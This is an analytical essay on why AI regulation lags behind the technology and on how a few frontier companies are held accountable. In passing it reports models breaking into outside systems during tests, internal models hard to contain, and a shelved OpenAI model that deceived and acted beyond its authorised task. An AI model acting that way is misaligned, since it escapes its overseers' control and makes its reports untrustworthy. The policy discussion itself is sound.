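Speed can also make existing rules too strict. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates won't work. Amodei expects AI to produce so many promising drugs that the system will become backlogged. When AI is used in fields such as medicine, he worries more about regulators delaying progress than missing risks.

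Bengio and colleagues agree that AI improves from month to month while major laws take years, but they treat this as only one of ten challenges for policymakers. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, researchers would have time to close the gaps in scientific understanding that account for three of the ten, such as the lack of reliable ways to explain a model's answers. But companies would still keep training data secret, and courts would still be unsure who is liable when a model causes harm. A fault in one popular model would still affect every product built on it, and companies could still move to countries with weaker rules. Speed makes many of these problems worse, but slower progress alone would not solve them.

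### What European experts expect

*Governing rapid technological change* provides the most direct evidence of what specialists think about the pace of AI. In April 2024, researchers at the think tank Demos Helsinki invited 203 experts in AI policy to a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to map disagreements rather than settle them. Of the 29 people who took part, 22 answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second.

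In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, "resulting in regulatory gaps". The rest were neutral. Of all respondents, 86% considered this outcome undesirable.

The respondent who dissented in the written comments called the lag argument old and "not universally true". They accepted that regulation trails innovation but did not see this as a failure. In their view, regulation sets out what a society values, and new technologies have to adapt to that. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law the EU adopted in 2016, doesn't need rewriting for each new product, because it applies to personal data whatever technology a company uses. Another view on the panel was that large language models such as ChatGPT are hardly compatible with the GDPR, yet had already spread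 widely. If so, the problem was a lack of enforcement rather than an outdated law.

The survey shows that people close to EU policymaking take the problem of speed seriously, including several who would have to deal with it. It doesn't show that speed causes regulatory gaps. The question combined fast development with regulatory gaps, so someone who expected gaps because of weak enforcement had no separate way to say so. Respondents also chose to take part, and the ten years don't end until 2034.

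Expert expectations can also go out of date. Only 9% of the panel thought it likely that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons in the next few years. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Few people in 2024 would have predicted this, though one short intervention doesn't prove the panel wrong.

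### Slow adoption and its limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the effects of AI will take decades to arrive. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, divides technological change into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into useful products. Diffusion then depends on people changing their habits and organisations changing how they work. Even if invention became arbitrarily fast, the later stages would still limit how quickly AI affected society.

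Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electrification barely showed up in productivity figures. Factories gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

AI is also slow to spread where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on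 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it good at spotting patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

The adoption figures support both sides, depending on what they measure. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users ignores how much they use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes a week for someone working 40 hours.

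The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that AI has so far looked like a normal technology in its economic effects, with average growth and US unemployment below 5%, but he does not think its risks are normal.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest on misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They say their argument about misuse was always a separate one, about whether new abilities help attackers more than defenders. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Examples would be better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help for hospitals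 and schools in finding flaws in their software.

But resilience also has to spread, and defenders can be slow to adopt new tools. Kapoor and Narayanan think freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, so restricting the best models gives defenders a few extra months at most. A hospital may need longer than that to find the money, hire someone and replace its old software. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but in cybersecurity it can leave the slowest organisations exposed to attack.

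Regulation also causes some of the slowness. Narayanan and Kapoor list the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices among the limits on AI in high-stakes work. They also say that Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind its rival Waymo largely because regulators revoked its licence. These cases show that public bodies can control a fast-moving technology when companies need their permission. They also mean that governments can't treat slow diffusion as a reason to do without rules, because diffusion might be faster without them.

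Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. This prediction supports their wider claim that people using AI tools can stay in control of advanced AI. That claim would look weaker if AI beat teams of trained forecasters by a clear margin.

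Later statements of the theory allow for more surprise. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) centres on the claim that a long causal chain connects better AI to effects on society, and says that "normal" does not mean predictable. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but add that institutions need serious reforms. Governments therefore have a lot to do in the time available, even if this expectation about the pace is right.

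### Badly written rules and weak enforcement

Lyria Bennett Moses lists four problems that new technology causes for law, and her list does not mention speed. A country could have all four even if it encountered only one new technology in a century. If the problem is that rules fit poorly with what people can now do, lawmakers can avoid much of it by choosing better targets for their rules.

Several failures of AI rules fit this account. The drafters of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models even though GPT-3 already existed, and they tied many duties to a model's release even though companies were already using models internally. More time would not have helped unless someone had also thought to ask about those cases.

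The Delphi panel was less convinced that drafting was the main problem. In the second round, its experts rated six ways to keep EU rules useful as AI changed. Adequate resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84% calling them important, followed by the power to update rules without a new law. Only 61% thought it important to have a technology-neutral definition of AI, one that doesn't depend on particular techniques. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, ranked last.

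EU telecommunications law is a better test than opinions about AI, because it has been through several changes of technology. *Governing rapid technological change* draws on the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who found that this law had adapted well so far, but that legislators' commitment to applying it flexibly had weakened over time. He concluded that lasting commitment matters more than clever drafting. One area of law can't settle the matter, though, and commitment has limits, since even a well-staffed agency can't enforce a duty that the law doesn't contain.

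### Political will and talk of speed

Governments in the United States have failed to act even on proposals that most people in the debate support. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't both want more transparency, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action on any of these. Companies can disclose their safety procedures whether models improve quickly or slowly, so the pace of progress is a poor excuse for not acting.

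Kapoor and Narayanan blame increasingly elaborate procedures and decades of accumulating veto points, meaning stages at which somebody can block a decision. These obstacles differ from a lack of will because they can stop a government that wants to act. A new president or a public scandal may change what politicians want without removing a single veto point. Company lobbying can work by changing politicians' minds or by using veto points to block a bill.

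Talk of speed can itself weaken the will to regulate. *Governing rapid technological change* notes that leading AI companies often describe AI as a race, and that this language frequently serves to limit oversight. If the first country to build a superhuman AI will gain a decisive advantage, any rule that slows a country down seems to put it at risk of losing. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such terms distort people's understanding of AI, misdirect public concern and hinder effective regulation.

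Dramatic language about AI can also lead to regulation. Amodei uses it to argue for mandatory testing, and public concern grew in 2026 partly because people inside AI companies said that AI was advancing dangerously fast. The effect of this language on regulation seems to depend on whether the speaker presents the main danger as losing a race or losing control of the technology.

Political will is also not enough. It can put AI on the agenda, but it doesn't remove the need to consult people, agree on a text and prepare companies to comply. The EU wanted to regulate AI before almost anyone else did, and it still took 51 months to get from its first proposal to the first duties on general-purpose models.

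### The case for waiting

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", in which people may build and sell a new technology without first getting approval. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes this as a position in which government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but not write special rules for AI in advance. On this view, a gap between technology and law is often useful because it gives people time to find out which fears are justified.

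Two earlier cases lend this some support. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that all encryption have a back door for officials. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan present both cases as warnings about AI, although they support far more regulation than Thierer does.

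Even Amodei accepts part of the case for waiting, since he preferred transparency laws until he thought the main risks were clear enough for binding rules. His disagreement with Thierer is therefore partly about timing.

Thierer's approach depends on existing law working well, and it may not. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether liability law can handle AI, because harm may be hard to trace to one design choice and several companies may share responsibility. Someone defamed by a chatbot knows whom to sue, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Compensation is also of little use after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company responsible.

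*Radical Optionality* accepts that markets give companies some reasons to be careful, but argues that delay is also risky. It proposes building the government's ability to act before anyone knows which rules will be needed. It assumes, among other things, that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form the change will take, and that governments will have to oversee it in some way. A reader who rejects the first assumption has less reason to hurry. But hiring specialists and collecting reports of accidents costs much less than a mistaken ban, and would be useful even if AI progress were slow.

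### Where the explanations disagree

US privacy law suggests that the law can fall behind even when a field isn't moving quickly. The country has no general federal privacy law, and companies were buying and selling personal records long before ChatGPT. One result, which Amodei describes, is that American agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk for surveillance or law enforcement. He says this gap predates AI, though AI makes the data far more revealing.

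The EU adopted the GDPR, which shows that lawmakers could write a general privacy law for much the same technology. Politics is therefore a better explanation than speed or the difficulty of drafting, especially since the government is one of the buyers. The case is only suggestive, because online tracking also changed a good deal over those years, and many other slow-moving fields, such as food and medical devices, do have federal rules. It shows that law can lag without rapid change, but it doesn't rule out that rapid change also makes a difference.

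Comparing governments that faced the same AI models is more informative, because the technology advanced at the same speed for all. Italy's privacy regulator used its existing powers under the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data four months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. China's rules on generative AI took effect eight and a half months after the launch, the EU's duties for general-purpose models after 32 months, and California's SB 53 after 37. Congress had passed no comparable law by autumn 2026.

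Speed can't account for these differences. Existing powers explain much of Italy's lead, and China could build on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The difference between California and Congress is especially hard to explain by technology, since both were dealing with the same companies. Industry influence alone doesn't easily explain it either, because many of those companies have their headquarters in California. The larger number of veto points in Washington is a better explanation.

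The comparison has limits. An order to one company is much easier to issue than a law covering a whole industry, and Italy lifted its order within about a month, after OpenAI made changes. China's government can also act without the consultation that a democracy requires, and one Delphi respondent gave that consultation as a legitimate reason for slowness. The dates also don't show whose rules reduced harm the most.

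Some AI harms don't require wide use, which is a problem for the diffusion theory. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during a test in January 2026, when it had no customers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses other 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, the software package distributor RubyGems, and an Australian government health portal. LawAI is concerned that EU and American state law may not require companies to report similar events.

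Misuse needs very few people. If one user in a million wanted to cause serious harm, there would be 700 such people among 700 million weekly users, even if the average worker used AI for only a few minutes a week. How many of them could succeed would depend on what the model can do, what safeguards it has and what else an attack requires, but not on how long ordinary companies take to reorganise their work around AI.

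The evidence therefore suggests that governments have more time to respond to some harms than to others. Job losses depend mostly on adoption, which gives governments years to watch and respond. Misuse depends on capability and access, and accidents inside a company can happen before the public knows a model exists. For both, capability trends such as METR's are more relevant than adoption figures.

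### Which explanations can be true together

Speed, drafting and political will can all help explain why rules lag behind AI. How far AI advances before a rule applies depends on the ratio of the delay to AI's doubling time, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the gap comes from each cause. Technology sets the doubling time, which is the same for every government, while politics, procedure and drafting determine the delay. The pace of AI explains why a four-year process that might be adequate for cars is a serious problem for frontier models, and politics explains most of the difference between governments.

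Good drafting also affects how much a given advance matters, because a well-drafted rule can stay useful through many doublings of AI capability. But even a durable rule needs an agency with the staff and determination to enforce it.

Slow diffusion and rapid capability growth can both be real. The only conflict is over the claim that the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to their impacts. That claim may be true of employment and economic growth, but it is hard to defend for cyberattacks or for models that companies use only internally. Recursive self-improvement could make it wrong for employment too, a possibility Narayanan takes seriously.

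When mistakes are reversible and somebody learns from the delay, the case for waiting is compatible with the argument that speed makes AI hard to govern. The two conflict when the harm could be sudden and permanent. The case for waiting is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that governments lack political will, because the same delay can look like patience to one person and neglect to another. One way to tell patience from neglect is to check what the government did while it waited. If it required companies to report incidents, hired people who could understand the reports and decided what evidence would make it act, it was using the time. If it did none of these, it will know little more when it writes a rule than it did at the start.

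## What a few companies control and whom they answer to

Frontier AI companies publish a good deal about their models, but few outsiders can question what they publish, and even fewer can overrule a decision before the company acts on it. A company is accountable when it has to explain its decisions and answer questions about them, and when someone else can judge those decisions and impose consequences. Most checks on AI developers lack at least one of these four elements or leave it to the company itself. Courts provide all four, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

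### A handful of developers

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. The cost of computing helps keep that number low. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, its documents showed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than five times the $141 billion it has raised. Suppliers accept such commitments because they expect Anthropic's revenue to keep growing, and a newcomer with no customers would find it much harder to persuade them.

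A few companies also control the largest data centres. Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. In November, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

AI capability is less concentrated than AI spending. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly come from Chinese developers and trail the best public models by some months.

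But the lag of open models looks short partly because people measure it against public models. Suppose the open models are six months behind the best public model. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about a threefold difference in time horizon. If the leading company has also been using a better model internally for six months, the open models are a year behind that model, which is a tenfold difference. The lag matters even more if the company is using the internal model to help build its successor.

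### What companies decide alone

Companies decide what to train. In the EU, the developer of a very large model may have to notify the Commission but doesn't need its permission, and American developers don't need a licence either. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve it. A decision that could affect nearly everyone is therefore presented to investors as commercial strategy.

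The companies also decide which models to use internally. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

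The sources are anonymous, and some may be trying to win an argument at work. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the gap, and some of the evidence is public. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Keeping models inside a company would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but not from accidents. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's own spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping a model internal might also let a company avoid many of the EU's duties, which begin at release, while still selling scientific results or business services the model helped produce. California and New York require summaries of internal risks, but companies don't need either state's approval before using a model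 internally.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much depends on the company even when it is cautious. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done.

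OpenAI had described the model as state of the art, so shelving it probably cost the company money. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and interpreted the results. If it had released the model with the same scores, the public might never have known how close the decision was. The US government had used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, but no American rule made a poor result in a deception test grounds for blocking a release.

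Finally, companies decide much of what outsiders get to know. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies non-profit organisations, says in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. Regulators can ask for more, but they have to know what to ask about, and they can't request test results for an internal model they have never heard of.

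### How speed widens this discretion

A quarterly report would be prompt in most industries, but an AI company may have already built on a new model by the time a regulator reads about its risks. Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 1 January and sends California a summary of the risks at the end of March. By then its engineers have used the model to write code, generate training data and design experiments for the next one. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in those three months. If an official reads the summary in April and objects, the company can switch the model off, but the model's work is already part of its successor.

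This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, happening inside one company before the public has seen the product. A late objection becomes harder to act on, because the company would have to discard newer work as well as the model that caused the concern. The company may also struggle to identify what to discard, since one model's contribution to the next is hard to separate from everything else that went into it.

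Speed also constrains companies, because one that waits three months for better safeguards may fall well behind a rival that doesn't. The public leaves executives wide discretion, but competition discourages them from using it cautiously. Some are cautious anyway. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve its security, though the public learned of the delay because the company chose to mention it.

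### Who can demand an answer

| Check | Who can demand an answer | What can follow from a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Executives and directors, and in some places a regulator | A delayed release, or a fine for breaking the framework |
| White House accord | A committee of the company's own board | An instruction to fix the problem, but no legal penalty |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees and the directors they elect | The trustees replace those directors |
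| OpenAI's foundation | Its board and its safety committee | The committee halts a release, or the foundation replaces directors |
| Shareholders | Investors, through votes and lawsuits | A lower share price or damages |
| Employees | Nobody has to answer them, but they can inform others | Publicity, resignations and trouble recruiting |
| State lawsuits | A court, after a state attorney general sues | Payments, or an order to change a product |

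### Safety frameworks and the White House accord

A company's safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will use if it finds them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but Stokel-Walker notes that the final decision on release belongs to Sam Altman, who also runs the business as chief executive, or to someone he designates.

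Companies are free to revise these frameworks, and some have made significant changes. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Either change might be sensible, because one careful company can't prevent a danger that its rivals create. But both changes weakened promises in the situation where competition would make them hardest to keep.

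Amodei values the flexibility of such frameworks, but a company can use that flexibility to drop a requirement because it doesn't work or merely because it is inconvenient, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. One remedy would be to let companies change their tests quickly but require them to explain each change to a regulator that can see the underlying results.

California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers partly accountable to the state. Each must follow the framework it publishes and justify any material change, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. The state can punish a company more easily for breaking a strict framework than for writing a weak one, which gives companies a reason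 to promise less.

The EU has a more serious penalty for companies that breach its rules on general-purpose models: a fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the maximum would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also demand documents and restrict a model's sale. On paper, these are the fullest accountability powers any public body has over these models, but the Commission has had them only since August 2026.

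On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to outside systems.
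2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training as well as release, which improves on laws that apply only once a product is sold. But every report under it goes no further than the company's own board. The accord creates no new legal duties, so a government that later found the controls inadequate would have nothing in it to enforce. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

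In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the signing only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Both views are compatible with the text, which says that laws might eventually give the measures a stronger basis. The text could also have some legal effect before then. If a company falsely tells investors or customers that it has these controls, they may have grounds to sue for deception, though that would punish the company for the false statement rather than for weak controls.

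### Trusts, foundations and shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to put someone other than ordinary investors in charge of their boards. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

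A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. Anthropic completed its share sale in November 2026, so this arrangement now governs a public company.

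The trust has real power over directors, but several things limit its value as an outside check. Before the share sale, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust is not public and that the trust doesn't have to make public filings. The trust also chooses its own new members. It can temporarily lose its board majority just because an appointment is slow. In early October, one of its four board seats was empty, which left the board evenly split between directors elected by the trust and directors elected by others, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

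The trustees in October were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. They may not need to be AI researchers, because a trust can hire experts, but they need enough information to notice when management's account is wrong.

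Their independence is also hard to judge from outside. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on the company while he was a trustee. But if trustees can hope for senior jobs at the company, they have a reason not to annoy its executives. A required waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would easily remove that reason.

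Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If executives make that decision, the trust's main remedy is to change the board afterwards, by which time the model may have millions of users. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so even that remedy could fail.

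Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL, explains that the trust's control over the board exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's usual rules. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. The structure protects managers from investors who want more caution as well as from those who want more profit at the expense of safety.

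OpenAI gives its non-profit foundation stronger formal powers. The foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's thresholds. This is an important exception to the rule that only management can stop a launch. Because the agreement is with a public official, OpenAI should find it harder to abandon than an internal policy.

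The committee belongs to OpenAI's parent foundation, however, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. OpenAI has partly separated the roles. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how the committee would act if safety conflicted with a major launch. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show this, because OpenAI presented it as the company's own decision.

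On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. A later review found that the cause of the dismissal was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. Still, the episode showed that a board's formal power has little effect if staff can threaten to leave and investors side with them.

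Ordinary shareholders can do less. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish regular accounts, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Both make it easier to question the company and get explanations from it. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance of interests that a public benefit corporation must strike, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model who owns no shares can't bring that kind of case.

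Shareholders may also object to caution rather than recklessness, because delaying a model can lower profits immediately, while any accident the delay prevents never appears in the accounts. Altman seems to accept that public markets add pressure. Basu reports that he postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

### Employees and courts

Employees often know about a problem months before any regulator does. They were the source for Mills's account of the internal models, and Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. Some staff have resigned publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).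 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called OpenAI's culture "broken". The company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism is especially relevant because the public depends on such reports for OpenAI's account of its own risks. But a resignation mostly supplies information. It doesn't oblige the company to reply in detail, and outsiders can rarely check which side is right. It also removes a critic from the company, who then can't warn anyone about the next problem.

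The law protects some of these disclosures. SB 53 covers employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. Reports to officials are probably better for questions that involve secret technical details, but they help the public only if the officials act on them.

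Competition for a small number of researchers does give companies one strong reason to listen. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and that rivals then became much more interested in those practices. Losing recruits is a real consequence for a company with a poor reputation on safety, though the account comes from an executive whose company benefits from the story. This pressure also depends on what researchers value. Employees who own shares stand to make money from a fast launch, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their bargaining power to reverse a decision by the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

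Courts can compel a company to hand over documents and make its executives answer under oath. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

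The public may learn more about OpenAI's internal decisions from these cases than from any safety report, because the company can't choose all the questions it has to answer. But the cases concern a product that people have used and harms that they say followed, and a court would find it much harder to deal with a model that has no customers and might cause harm later. A judgement in 2028 about a chatbot from 2025 would also come after several generations of newer models, though it could still change what companies think they can get away with.

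### Who writes the rules

Companies help decide what the law will require of them, and they can use their knowledge of the technology to choose where the rules are strict and where they are weak.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, would require a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI. This would be a much heavier duty than any in current federal law. But Khan points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore weaken as models came out faster, unless the agency grew to match.

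The proposal would also require companies to publish their safety frameworks and reports, but each company would write its own and decide what to redact for reasons such as security or trade secrets. The proposal's yearly outside audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether it had redacted too much. Khan's remedy is to have companies file complete versions confidentially with a regulator and to have someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions.

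OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, including California's and New York's. Congress could cancel those laws with one sentence of legislation, while CAISI might need years to develop ways to measure dangers such as loss of control. Khan warns that the United States could lose working state laws before the federal system is ready. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI completes its first evaluations.

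What a company proposes publicly can also differ from what it circulates privately. Amodei's June proposal relied on evaluators that the government ran or authorised, and let officials block dangerous models. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

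The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Drafts often change, and a company may weaken a bill because it thinks a stronger one can't pass. The criticism had an effect only because somebody leaked the text. If companies had to publish the bills they send to legislators, other people could object before politicians became attached to a draft.

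Companies also gain influence through political spending. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in initial backing. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals.

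The companies want different things, so politicians don't hear a single industry view. But when AI companies fund both sides of a debate, an idea that none of them likes is harder to advance. Spending against one sponsor of a law can also discourage other legislators, even those the donor has never contacted. These sums don't show that a company bought any particular vote. The effects of the spending are also hard to measure, because there is no record of the bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

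### Whether concentration helps oversight

Some parts of oversight are easier because there are few developers. Khan argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. Even if proper assessment needed ten times as many at each company, 300 people could cover all five, and many government agencies are already larger than that. Trump could gather the heads of most leading companies around one table, which would be impossible if hundreds of firms were building frontier models.

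Spreading control of AI more widely also creates risks. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and a regulator may not know who is running the model. Breaking up the leading companies could create more competitors under pressure to release quickly. People who want less concentration therefore have to explain how a government would stop a dangerous model that many groups could build.

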